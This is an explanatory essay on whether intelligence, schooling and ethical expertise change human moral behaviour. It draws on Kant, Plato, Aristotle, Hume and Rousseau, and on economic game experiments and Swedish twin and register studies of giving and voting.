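# Whether greater intelligence, education and moral expertise change human moral conduct

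## What would count as ability changing moral conduct?

Moral philosophers have long asked whether people who are more intelligent, better educated or better trained in ethics also behave better, and psychologists and economists now try to measure the answer. They give people reasoning tests and then watch how they share money, keep agreements or report a die roll that nobody else saw. They also compare people who had to stay at school longer because a law changed with people who narrowly missed the change. Some philosophers have checked whether professors of ethics behave better than other professors.

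Greater ability could affect moral conduct in three ways. It might leave a person's values intact and change only how well he serves them. It might refine his values, so that he cares more about other people, or about more of them. Or it might erode them, for instance because someone who can argue against any rule stops feeling bound by it. The effect could differ between kinds of ability. For example, intelligence could leave values unchanged while certain kinds of schooling refine them.

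People now ask this question about artificial intelligence too, because developers are building systems whose abilities grow quickly and want to know whether good conduct comes with ability or needs separate work. Humans are the obvious source of evidence, although people disagree about how much of it applies to machines.

### Values, competence and power

Values are what a person wants for its own sake, including how much weight he gives to other people's interests. Competence is skill at predicting, planning and carrying out means to one's ends, whatever the ends are. Intelligence, meaning general cognitive ability as reasoning tests measure it, makes up a good part of competence, though knowledge and practice contribute as well. Power is the capacity to affect other people's outcomes, especially with little risk of having to answer for it. Competence and power often arrive together, since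 skilled people tend to rise, but a foolish heir has power without much competence and a brilliant prisoner has the reverse. (Experiments on power pull them apart by giving some participants control over others.)

Moral judgment is what a person thinks is right, and moral conduct is what they do in morally relevant situations. A questionnaire about theft measures judgment, while a count of missing stock measures conduct. Much of the conduct researchers study is prosocial behaviour, such as giving, voting or donating blood, which benefits others at some personal sacrifice. Moral expertise, meaning professional knowledge of ethical theory and skill in moral argument, bears directly on judgment, but whether it also changes conduct is a separate question.

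Conduct can change while values stay the same. For example, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone one fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant declines to credit him with acting from honesty, because "his own advantage required it".

Suppose this man wants only money. Overcharging a customer gains him £2, but if the customer finds out, he loses trade worth £40. As a young man he believes that one customer in a hundred will notice, which makes the expected loss 40p, so he overcharges. Later, with more experience or better reasoning, he works out that one in ten notices. The expected loss is now £4, so he stops. His conduct has improved, perhaps permanently, but he still wants only money.

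A little notation makes the point general. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of discovery, *L* the loss if discovery comes, and *c* how much the shopkeeper would mind having cheated somebody even if nobody ever knew. He cheats when

*g* > *pL* + *c*.

Competence corrects the shopkeeper's estimates of *p* and *L*, and his values set *c*. Power changes the actual *p* or *L*. If the only rival shop in town closes, his customers have nowhere else to go, so *L* falls towards zero and he may begin to overcharge even though his competence and values haven't changed. Someone who sees only his prices can't tell which of these has changed. We can learn about *c* only from cases where *pL* is zero, or near it, for everybody.

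Kant would divide *c* further. He holds that only action from duty has true moral worth, and that kindness out of natural sympathy, however amiable, has none. Researchers cannot tell the two motives apart by counting gifts or lies. For the empirical question, both belong to a person's values, since either can make him treat others well when he has nothing to gain.

### Three games, and what each answer predicts

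Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people play games for real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With one common set of payoffs, both get £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (£5 instead of £3) or defects (£1 instead of nothing). Two players who care only about their own money will both defect and get £1 each, although they would have got £3 each if both had cooperated.

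If the same two players repeat the game instead of playing it once, a defector has to consider how the other will respond. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, and always defects after that. Steady cooperation then brings an average total of 3/(1 − *d*), while defecting now brings 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. In that case even a player with no concern for his partner has reason to cooperate, though, like the shopkeeper, he needs the foresight to see it.

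The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players receive £10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each pound a player puts in yields £2 for the group but only 50p for that player, so each player earns the most by giving nothing, even though the group earns the most if everyone gives everything.

The dictator game involves no strategy. One player receives a sum, such as £10, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the anonymous version, neither player learns who the other was. A player who cares only about his own money keeps the whole sum.

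Experimenters measure honesty with tasks in which they cannot tell whether any one person lied. For example, a participant rolls a die in private and gets more money the higher the number he reports. If everyone is honest, each number should make up about a sixth of the reports, so experimenters can tell from a surplus of high numbers how much the group lied.

The three answers make these predictions for people of greater ability, as against people of less:

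| Effect of ability on values | Repeated dealings | One anonymous encounter | Undetectable cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them intact | More cooperation | No difference, once everybody understands the rules | No difference |
| Refines them | More cooperation | More cooperation, larger gifts | Less cheating |
| Erodes them | More cooperation, as long as it pays | Less cooperation, smaller gifts | More cheating |

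The predictions for repeated dealings are practically the same in every case. Even a strong link between intelligence and cooperation among people who will meet again would not show why they cooperate. They might care about doing right, want repeat business, or be waiting for a better chance to cheat. Only anonymous encounters and undetectable lies remove the concern about future consequences, so only they can reveal a change of values.

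Even in anonymous one-shot games, differences in conduct may not reflect differences in values. Participants must understand the rules, especially in the prisoner's dilemma, where a confused player may cooperate by mistake. If brighter players see sooner that defection earns more, they will cooperate less even with the same values, and intelligence will appear to have eroded their morals. Confusion is less of a problem in the dictator game, because it is easy to see that keeping £10 leaves the player with £10. Participants may also doubt that they are anonymous, or act out of habits formed in daily life, where people usually do meet again. Cheating must also be equally safe for everyone. Tax evasion would be a poor test because a clever evader is less likely to be caught than a clumsy one.

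### Philosophers on knowledge and virtue

Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924) gives the classic statement of the claim that knowledge is enough for right action. Socrates observes there that most people think a man can know what is best and still do something else, because pleasure or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. He replies that if "good" just means pleasant on the whole and "bad" painful on the whole, as his companions agree, then "he did evil because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he accepted a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good". Nobody would knowingly do that, so the man must have misjudged the sizes of the good and the evil. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and the remedy is an art of measurement. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is a form of ignorance, and that no one willingly goes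 after what he thinks evil.

Socrates' argument mostly concerns the agent's own pleasures and pains, such as the disease and poverty that follow from too much food and drink. A man who learns to weigh those has gained competence. To show that he will also treat other people decently, Socrates needs the further premise that honourable action is also more pleasant, which his companions accept almost without argument. Without that premise, the argument does not establish the strongest form of the refinement answer, that people who are taught will act well, although it sounds as if it does.

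Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that the Socratic view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", since people do act against their own judgment. He explains this by distinguishing different ways of knowing. A man may have knowledge without using it, as when he is asleep or drunk. Or he may know the general rule that dry food is good for every man but fail to register that the food in front of him is dry. In the grip of passion he can still say the right things, but Aristotle thinks this means no more than a drunk reciting the verses of Empedocles or an actor speaking his lines. He partly agrees with Socrates in the end, because he holds that passion overcomes the perception of the particular case and not knowledge proper. His point about talk matters for measuring moral conduct, because fluent and correct moral judgment is weak evidence of how a person will act.

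Plato also wrote the opposing case, in the *Lesser Hippias*, or *Hippias Minor*. Socrates asks the sophist Hippias, who is skilled at arithmetic, who could lie most reliably about 3 times 700. The answer is Hippias himself, because an ignorant man who tried to lie might give the right answer by accident. Likewise, a runner who can lose on purpose is better than one who cannot help losing. Socrates extends the analogy through archery and medicine to the soul, and concludes that whoever does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias refuses to accept this, and Socrates admits that he cannot accept it either.

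Scholars have looked to the word "if" for a way to avoid this conclusion. *The Sage and the Sophist* reports O'Brien's reading, in which the "if" alludes to the doctrine that nobody errs voluntarily, so the description fits no one. Stefou argues similarly in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?* that the just man refuses to commit injustice because he does not wish to. On either reading, the skill can be used for good or ill, and something other than skill determines how a person uses it. Kant holds much the same about intelligence, which he says may become "extremely bad and mischievous" if the will behind it is not good.

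In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason finds out what is true and what causes what, and that neither discovery moves anyone who does not already care about the outcome. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume concludes that reason is "the slave of the passions", and that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger involves no error of reasoning. He still thinks reasoning affects conduct, because it can change people's means and derived wishes without changing their basic desires. A man who wants a fruit for its flavour, for example, stops wanting it when he learns that it tastes bad. On this first answer, ability can change conduct while leaving basic values intact. A modern descendant of this view is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost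 any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.

Hume's argument, if correct, shows only that reasoning alone cannot supply a new basic desire. School and university involve much besides reasoning, including teachers, novels and new friends, and any of these might give a person sympathies they did not have before. Evidence that education changes values would therefore not refute his thesis. Hume also noticed that people easily mistake calm desires, such as benevolence, for reason, so an educated person who seems to act kindly on principle may be acting from a quiet fondness for others.

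Rousseau's *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts* (1750) gave the third answer. The Academy of Dijon had asked whether the revival of learning had purified morals, and Rousseau won its prize with the reply that souls had become corrupt as the sciences and arts advanced. He thought learning gives people a polish, "the appearance of all the virtues without the possession of any". When everyone has the same good manners, he argued, nobody can tell a friend from an enemy until a critical occasion, when it is too late. The difficulty with repeated dealings is similar, because when everyone has reasons to be agreeable, agreeable behaviour is weak evidence of their values.

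His evidence is much weaker than his diagnosis. He contrasts learned Athens with unlettered Sparta, and early Rome with the Rome of the poets, and he treats foreign conquest as a sign of moral decay. He picked these cases himself, and in several of them wealth, empire and city life grew along with learning. He also writes about whole societies, and a nation could grow worse as its learning spreads even if its learned members were no worse than their neighbours.

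### Measuring ability and finding causes

Modern researchers compare individuals, usually many of them. They report intelligence as IQ, on a scale with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115, and a little over two per cent score above 130. Researchers can also use standard deviations to compare things measured on different scales. If one standard deviation more intelligence goes with a tenth of a standard deviation more giving, the pattern may be real across thousands of people, but knowing a person's IQ would help very little in predicting how much he gives.

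A plain association of this kind is a gradient, which does not by itself show that ability changes conduct. People with high scores tend to have had better-off parents, more schooling and higher incomes, and donating £50 reduces a rich person's comfort less than a poor person's. Conduct can also affect schooling, as when a child stays at school longer because they get on with teachers and classmates. Researchers can adjust statistically for factors such as income or family background, but only if they have measured them well.

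Comparing identical twins controls for many influences that researchers have not measured. Identical twins who grew up together share their parents, their neighbourhood and practically all their genes. If one stayed at school two years longer and now gives more or votes more often than the other, none of those shared things can explain the difference. But whatever made one twin leave earlier, perhaps an illness or a difference in temperament, may also have affected later conduct. And because twins' schooling differs little, mistakes in recording it make up a larger part of the recorded difference, which tends to pull the estimated effect of schooling towards zero.

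A natural experiment is a reform or accident that changes one factor for some people and not for others like them. Suppose a law raises the school leaving age for everyone born after a certain date. Children born a few weeks before or after that date hardly differ otherwise, so a later difference in their conduct probably comes from the law. If the law adds 0.3 of a year of schooling on average and raises election turnout by 1.5 percentage points, the estimated effect of a full year is 1.5 ÷ 0.3, or 5 percentage points, as long as the law affected turnout only through schooling. This estimate applies to pupils who would otherwise have left school earlier, and may not hold for those who were going to university anyway. Accidents that raise only intelligence are much harder to find, so studies of intelligence rely more on gradients and laboratory games than studies of schooling do.

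Even a sound causal estimate can leave open which of the three answers is true. If an extra year at school makes people vote more, they may have come to care more about their fellow citizens, or they may have learned how to register and fill in the form.

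## Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

In a laboratory, researchers can control how long two people interact, so they can study cooperation that benefits the cooperator separately from cooperation that requires a sacrifice. More intelligent people cooperate considerably more in long interactions, but the results for single encounters conflict.

Most of the older evidence on repeated interactions compares whole universities. For decades, psychologists and economists had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas without testing their intelligence, but American universities report their students' average score on the SAT, an entrance test. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) matched these averages to experiments run between 1959 and 2003 and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100 points on their school's average. Jones writes on Econlib,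 an economics website, that he collected every study he could find and recorded other features of each, such as whether the school was private and whether the experimenters paid in cash. The result held when he accounted for these features. Still, universities with high scores differ from others in many ways that he couldn't record, and a school average doesn't show whether the higher-scoring students were the ones who cooperated more.

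Two smaller studies had measured the players' own intelligence. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins knowingly play 100 rounds against each other. The correlation between a pair's average IQ and how often both cooperated was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Terhune (1974), using games of 150 rounds, had found a correlation of only 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

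### Sorting players by test score

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) assigned participants to groups themselves. According to the working paper behind the article (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos 2016, revised 2017), they recruited 792 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Warwick, for a series of two-day experiments.

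On the first day the students took a Raven test, in which each question shows a grid of patterns with one piece missing and eight options to fill the gap. A day or two later, those who scored above the median came to one session and the rest to another. The experimenters didn't tell them how they had been divided, and of the hundred or so students asked afterwards, only one or two guessed that it had to do with intelligence. In the main experiment, 66 students played in high-scoring sessions and 64 in low-scoring ones, and the two groups were similar in personality and cultural background.

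A computer paired the players anonymously and at random. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average, and then everybody got a new partner. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Each point was worth 0.4p.

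Defecting on a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 points. If it also ends cooperation for good, the defector earns 25 instead of 48 in every later round, a loss of 23 each time. When the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). A player who cares only about his own points does best to keep cooperating if

23*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2,

which is true whenever *d* is above 0.08. At 0.75, he would be giving up an expected 69 points to gain 2.

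For roughly the first 20 rounds, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups had statistically indistinguishable cooperation rates. The rates then diverged, until the high-scoring groups were cooperating between 80 and 90 per cent of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40 per cent.

Proto and colleagues tested whether more intelligent groups would still cooperate when the future mattered less, by cutting the chance of a further round to 50 per cent for another 110 students. Cooperation was low in both the higher- and lower-scoring groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose. This suggests that intelligence does not simply make people more inclined to cooperate.

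This can happen even though 0.5 is far above 0.08, because the 0.08 threshold assumes a partner who will reciprocate, and a player can't be sure that a stranger will. A player who opens with cooperation against someone who always defects loses 13 points (earning 12 instead of 25). Against someone who cooperates until the other player defects, steady cooperation earns an expected 67 points more than defection in the longer games, but only 21 more in the shorter ones. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk if at least 16 per cent of partners reciprocate in the longer games, or 38 per cent in the shorter ones. Proto and colleagues estimated from the players' moves that about 40 per cent of high scorers and 23 per cent of low scorers were reciprocating by the end of the shorter games. That put the high scorers almost exactly at the break-even point and the low scorers well below it, so among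 low scorers defecting earned more.

In the longer games, by contrast, the low scorers' defection doesn't look like successful greed, because it lost them money. Some 44 per cent of them always defected, which earned about 29 points a round, when reciprocating would have earned 36 even against the same players. They couldn't have known these figures, since each player saw only his own games.

### Errors in carrying out a strategy

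Three further games helped narrow down the cause. In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 48 points each, but a hunter who goes after a hare gets a safe 25 whatever the other does. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different places. If they meet, the one who prefers that place gets 48 and the other gets 25. If they don't meet, both get nothing. The fair solution is to alternate between the two places. Proto and colleagues also devised a version of this game that allows a compromise. Both players get 48 if both give way and 10 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 52 and the other gets 12.

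| Game | Good arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | Gain of 2 | Large, and grows with play |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both give way | Gain of 4 | Large, and grows with play |
| Stag hunt | Both hunt the stag | Loss of 23 | None |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns | Loss of 25 or 48 | High scorers find the arrangement more readily, but both groups keep to it equally well |

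Intelligence made a lasting difference to earnings only in games where breaking a good arrangement brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later. In those games, the more and less intelligent groups differed in what players did just after a successful round. Proto and colleagues count defecting after mutual cooperation as an error because it lowered a player's total earnings under every strategy they detected. In the prisoner's dilemma, such errors made up only 2.5 per cent of choices after mutual cooperation, but low scorers made more of them.

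Small differences of this kind add up. If each player slips in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair that starts by cooperating in a game of average length has a 94 per cent chance of getting through the remaining three rounds without a slip. If each player slips in 5 per cent of rounds, the chance falls to 74 per cent. Players in both groups nearly always answered defection with defection, so one slip usually ended the pair's cooperation. People who have met defectors are also less likely to start by cooperating with a new partner.

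The proposed cause of the slips is goal neglect, in which someone knows a rule and can repeat it but fails to apply it. In an experiment by Duncan and colleagues (2008), people watched pairs of letters and numbers and had to read out the item on the right if it was a letter. Occasionally a sign appeared, either a plus, which meant carry on, or a minus, which meant switch to the left. Those with lower intelligence scores tended to ignore the sign, although they had understood the instruction. Likewise, a student may decide to cooperate as long as his partner does, then take the extra 2 points because they are immediately available.

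Proto and colleagues express this in a formula for noisy choice. If the better move is worth Δ more to the player than the worse one, counting future rounds, he makes the worse move with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(λΔ)).

Here λ measures how accurately the player chooses. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and when λ is large he rarely makes a mistake. Intelligence raises λ. The player's goals enter only through Δ, which can include only his own earnings. The mechanism therefore does not depend on concern for the other player, and a completely selfish person who becomes better at following his own plan will cooperate more.

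The simplest version of the formula doesn't quite fit the results. It implies that intelligence should matter about equally wherever a mistake loses the same number of points. By the working paper's estimates, a mistake lost about 17 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 16 in the battle of the sexes, yet intelligence strongly predicted mistakes in the first game and only weakly, if at all, in the second. If people with lower intelligence scores were careless in general, they would have made more mistakes in both games. They seem to have gone wrong mainly where the wrong move brought an immediate reward, which is a little like Socrates' point that near pleasures look bigger than distant ones.

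There is some evidence that the abler players did not care more about their partners. Proto and colleagues asked some of the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups answered alike. People's reports of their own motives are weak evidence, and a small sample could miss a modest difference. The groups' similar start and the low cooperation in shorter games are better evidence, because an abler group that cared more about its partners should have cooperated more from the first round. Still, these results show only that selfish players could have produced the pattern.

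The results also call for some caution because players in a session influence each other, so the main experiment is closer to a comparison of four high-scoring groups with four low-scoring ones than to a study of 130 independent people. One unusual session can shift an average, as the exception in the shorter games did. The same authors later found the same divergence in another country, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

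They also grouped students by personality and had them play the longer prisoner's dilemma. Agreeableness, which covers altruism and trust, is the trait closest to what this question calls values. Among the 114 students grouped by agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end. Incentives seem to have mattered more than initial goodwill once students had learned how their partners behaved.

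In another 122 students, conscientiousness lowered cooperation. The working paper traces this to one component, cautiousness, which is low in people who say they jump into things without thinking. Cooperating with a stranger means risking the 12-point outcome, and cautious students were less willing to do so. In their abstract, Proto and colleagues describe the effects of both traits as significant but transitory, while the effect of intelligence lasted.

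### When abler and less able players meet

Outside laboratories, people usually deal with others of varying ability. A more able player might exploit a less able partner or lead them to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups sorted by intelligence with mixed groups among 214 participants in Heidelberg, using the same payoffs and a 75 per cent chance of another round.

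Low scorers gained from being in mixed groups, while high scorers lost a little. Over the first 20 games, groups of only low scorers cooperated about 22 percentage points less than mixed groups and earned 5.6 points less per round. Groups of only high scorers cooperated about 10 percentage points more than mixed groups and earned 2.5 points more per round. In later games, the high-scoring groups' advantage over the mixed groups was no longer statistically significant, but the low-scoring groups stayed just as far behind. Total earnings were higher when high and low scorers played together.

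High scorers were stricter in mixed groups, so generosity on their part does not explain why low scorers benefited. Game theorists rank the common strategies by harshness. The harshest is always to defect. Next is grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the partner first defects and never again after that. Tit for tat, which is to copy the partner's last move, is milder because it allows cooperation to resume. The mildest is always to cooperate. In the mixed groups, high scorers were less likely to keep cooperating after a partner defected on them than high scorers playing among themselves.

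Proto and colleagues also attribute this to errors. They distinguish between players who lose track of their strategy and players who know what it requires but press the wrong button. Among players sorted by score, low scorers pressed the wrong button in an estimated 7.1 per cent of moves and high scorers in 2.8 per cent. Where such mistakes are rare, tit for tat does better than grim trigger, because under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the game. As mistakes become more common, restored cooperation soon breaks down again, so forgiveness earns less and the harsher strategies spread. At very high error rates, only constant defection survives.

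In the mixed groups, the rate at which low scorers pressed the wrong button fell to 4.2 per cent. Constant defection was the best fit for 13 per cent of their play, down from 29 per cent. They seem to have learned from partners who consistently rewarded cooperation and punished defection. The strategy estimates are rougher than the earnings estimates, because grim trigger and tit for tat look identical as long as nobody defects.

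None of these players knew how well their partners had scored. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told some participants roughly how their ability compared with their partner's, and did not tell the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation. Higher scorers cooperated less when they knew about the difference, and their lower-scoring partners more often got the 12 points that go to a cooperator whose partner defects.

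Lambrecht and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust, since an able player may doubt that the other understands why cooperation is worthwhile. But behavior in the battle of the sexes game suggests a less innocent motive. When coordinating gave one player 48 points and the other 25, players who knew they had scored higher than their partner on the test tried to force the outcome they preferred. When the smaller share was only 12, they gave way. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that a less able player would resist such a bad deal, so pushing for it was pointless. If they are right, the abler players pressed their advantage where they expected it to work. A partner's test score has no bearing on how much his interests count, so people who cooperated out of concern for their partners should have had little reason to treat low scorers worse.

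Jones attributes the link between intelligence and cooperation partly to patience and partly to perceptiveness, meaning the ability to work out which game one is in. Both are forms of competence, and a perceptive person will also notice when cooperation doesn't pay.

### Playing once

One-shot games test values better than repeated games do, because a selfish player can't benefit in later rounds from cooperating now. More intelligent players have been kinder in some one-shot games and less kind in others.

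Burks and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, studied about a thousand trainee truck drivers rather than the usual university students. The drivers played a version of the dilemma in which one person moves first. The first driver could send money to a second, who then decided how much to send back, and the experimenters doubled whatever either of them sent. The game ended there, so a selfish second driver would send nothing back, and a selfish first driver who foresaw this would send nothing either.

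As Proto and colleagues summarise the results, drivers with higher IQ scores sent more when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to a partner who had been generous and less to one who had not. The abler drivers may have sent more because they expected to gain from it, since many second movers do repay trust and these drivers had more accurate beliefs about what others would do. The second driver had nothing further to gain, so the returns suggest that abler people hold more firmly to reciprocity, which includes treating the ungenerous worse.

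*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports the opposite result. The experiment addressed why so many people cooperate in a single round even though defecting earns more. One hypothesis was that human brains evolved among people who met repeatedly, so seeing a video image of another participant would make the choice feel less anonymous and increase cooperation. Another was that more intelligent people would defect more because of better understanding rather than different values, since they are more likely to grasp the features of the experiment that make defection pay.

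The formula for noisy choice suggests how the two results could fit together. If two people have identical values and each prefers defecting by a margin of 10 points, the one with a λ of 0.1 will cooperate by mistake 27 per cent of the time, and the one with a λ of 0.3 about 5 per cent of the time. An observer would think the first person much kinder. Noise pulls everybody's choices towards the middle, so in a game where most clear-headed players defect, less accurate players look generous. Among the truck drivers, the same noise would make less accurate players return too little to generous partners and too much to mean ones, which fits the pattern that Burks and colleagues found. This may not be the true explanation of either study, but it shows how intelligence could appear to make people morally worse in one experiment and better in another while their values stayed the same.

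The dictator game should be less open to this problem, though not free of it, since a person who means to keep everything can only err by giving. Its results are mixed even within single studies. *Too smart to be selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2013) found that students with higher SAT scores in mathematics gave more in a dictator game, while students with higher university grades gave less. In the same study, students with higher grades were more generous when they instead made a series of small choices between ways of dividing money.

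Some of the disagreement may come from lumping together different kinds of giving. In *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. (A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.) People who did well on the test more often chose to help the other person when it cost them little or nothing. People who did badly more often chose equal shares or kept the other person's payoff down. In one of the two studies, the reflective participants were also less willing to make large sacrifices. Reflective people could therefore look kinder in an experiment where helping costs little than in one where it requires a real loss. Part of this may again be competence, since people have to do the arithmetic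 to notice that a gift would cost them little compared with what the other person gains.

### Does thinking longer make people selfish?

People with different test scores also differ in upbringing and much else, which makes the effect of intelligence hard to isolate. Experimenters can, however, vary how long people think. Such experiments help test the idea that ability erodes values, because if people are kind by impulse and talk themselves out of it when they have time to reason, more reasoning power might well make them worse.

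In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) proposed that people carry a habit of cooperating into the laboratory from daily life, where cooperation usually benefits them because they meet the same people again. On this account, people who have time to reflect realise that an anonymous one-shot game is different and keep their money. In one experiment, participants played a public goods game in groups of four. Those who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than those who had to wait at least that long.

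However, many participants in the hurried condition failed to answer in time, and the result depends heavily on whether they are counted. Excluding them can make hurried people look more generous than they are, because people who take long to decide may be confused or reluctant to give, and they are dropped from only one of the two conditions. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) coordinated a replication in 21 laboratories. When they excluded everyone who had broken the time limits, hurried participants gave about 10 percentage points more, but when they included everyone, hurried participants gave 0.4 points less. Only the second comparison preserves random assignment, and it does not support the hypothesis.

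Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies that encouraged intuition in various ways, such as time pressure or a distracting memory task. He found that intuition increased cooperation by 17 per cent when cooperating could not serve a participant's own interest, and made no difference when it could, as his theory predicts. Kvarven and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, pooled 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically detectable without six experiments that had urged people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Telling people to follow their feelings in a decision about sharing comes close to telling them to share. The later analysis seems the better guide because it agrees with the large replication, whose investigators had fixed their methods in advance.

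Response times in the repeated games are another reason not to equate speed with kindness, since a quick choice may only be a familiar one. In the high-scoring groups of Proto and colleagues, players took less time to cooperate than to defect, while in the low-scoring groups there was little difference. Cooperation had become routine for the high scorers because it had worked, and they stopped to think before defecting.

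The evidence counts against the hypothesis that reasoning makes people selfish, but the one-shot games do not establish that it makes them kind. More intelligent players have not consistently given more or less when they had nothing to gain, as they should have if intelligence changed people's values much. Greater competence, without better character, is enough to explain the large effect in repeated games. Intelligence could still have a small effect on values. Most of these players were students dividing a few pounds, and differences in accuracy could hide a modest difference in concern for others or create the appearance of one.

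## Are more intelligent people more generous and more honest?

Intelligence test scores predict generosity unreliably in laboratory games, perhaps partly because players divide small sums that an experimenter has just given them. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) instead used Swedish government records to find out what 1.2 million people had done with their own money and time. More intelligent people gave to charity and voted considerably more often. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from intelligence itself, and whether it reflects people's values.

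Until the late 1990s Sweden required nearly all men to enlist for military service at 18 or 19, and the army tested their logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. High scorers got more attractive positions, so the men had a reason to try hard. The study covers men born between 1951 and 1979, who were around fifty on average when the registers recorded their conduct.

A man counted as a donor if he made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, when donors could get a tax reduction. Charities reported the gifts to the tax agency and a donor only had to supply his identity number, so skill with tax forms was unlikely to affect who counted as a donor. A man counted as a voter if he voted in the 2009 European Parliament election, in which turnout was 45.5 per cent. He counted as having an eco-friendly car if anyone in his household owned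 one that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015.

The table shows how much more common each kind of conduct was for each additional standard deviation of ability. The relative increases are the published figures from Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*. The percentage points come from the 2023 version of the paper, where Elinder and Erixson describe their methods at length.

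| Conduct | All men, relative increase | All men, percentage points | Women, percentage points | Within pairs of twin brothers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 40% | 7.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Voted | 31% | 12.8 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% | 1.7 | 0.9 (not statistically significant) | Positive, but not statistically significant in the published version |

The women were about 3,200 volunteers, so they may not resemble Swedish women in general.

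Men with the top score on the army's nine-point scale were more than five times as likely to have given as men with the lowest, and more than three times as likely to have voted. But only 3 or 4 per cent of men are in each of those groups. Across all men, the correlations with the score are roughly 0.19 for giving, 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for the cars, so a man's score would poorly predict whether he gives.

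### What the twins show

More intelligent men tend to have more intelligent and wealthier parents, who may have brought them up to vote and give to charity. To account for this, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers. The 2023 version of their study has 5,890 pairs and the published version has 5,786, according to Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*.

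Among the twins taken as individuals, an intelligence score one standard deviation higher went with a rate of giving to charity 7.6 percentage points higher and a rate of voting 12.9 points higher, close to the figures for all men. Between brothers in the same pair, the same difference in score went with gaps of 4.7 points for giving and 4.8 for voting, which are 38 and 63 per cent smaller. Much of the apparent effect of intelligence on voting therefore seems to come from something the brothers had in common, perhaps parents who talked about politics.

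Random error in the test could also cause part of the drop. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variation in scores is luck, such as a bad night's sleep, and that twins' scores correlate at 0.7. Differences within pairs then make up only 30 per cent of the total variation, and luck, which twins don't share, makes up a third of those differences. The twin estimate would be a third too small, while the whole-population estimate would be only a tenth too small. When Elinder and Erixson corrected for this using published figures on the test's reliability, their results hardly changed, which suggests that shared background explains most of the drop.

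The twin comparison does not fully control for genes, because many of the twins were fraternal, and fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than ordinary brothers. In a related paper, *Cognitive ability, health policy, and the dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination*, Elinder, Erixson and Öhman (2023) expect about half of same-sex twin pairs to be identical. Identical twins also tend to have more similar test scores, so most of the differences in ability used for the estimate come from fraternal pairs. If some of the genes that raise test scores also make people more patient or more sympathetic, a brother who inherited more of them would give more even if his intelligence had no effect on his giving.

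Elinder and Erixson adjusted for personality using a psychologist's rating of each recruit after an interview. But the army wanted to assess emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, not kindness, and the registers contain no measure of empathy.

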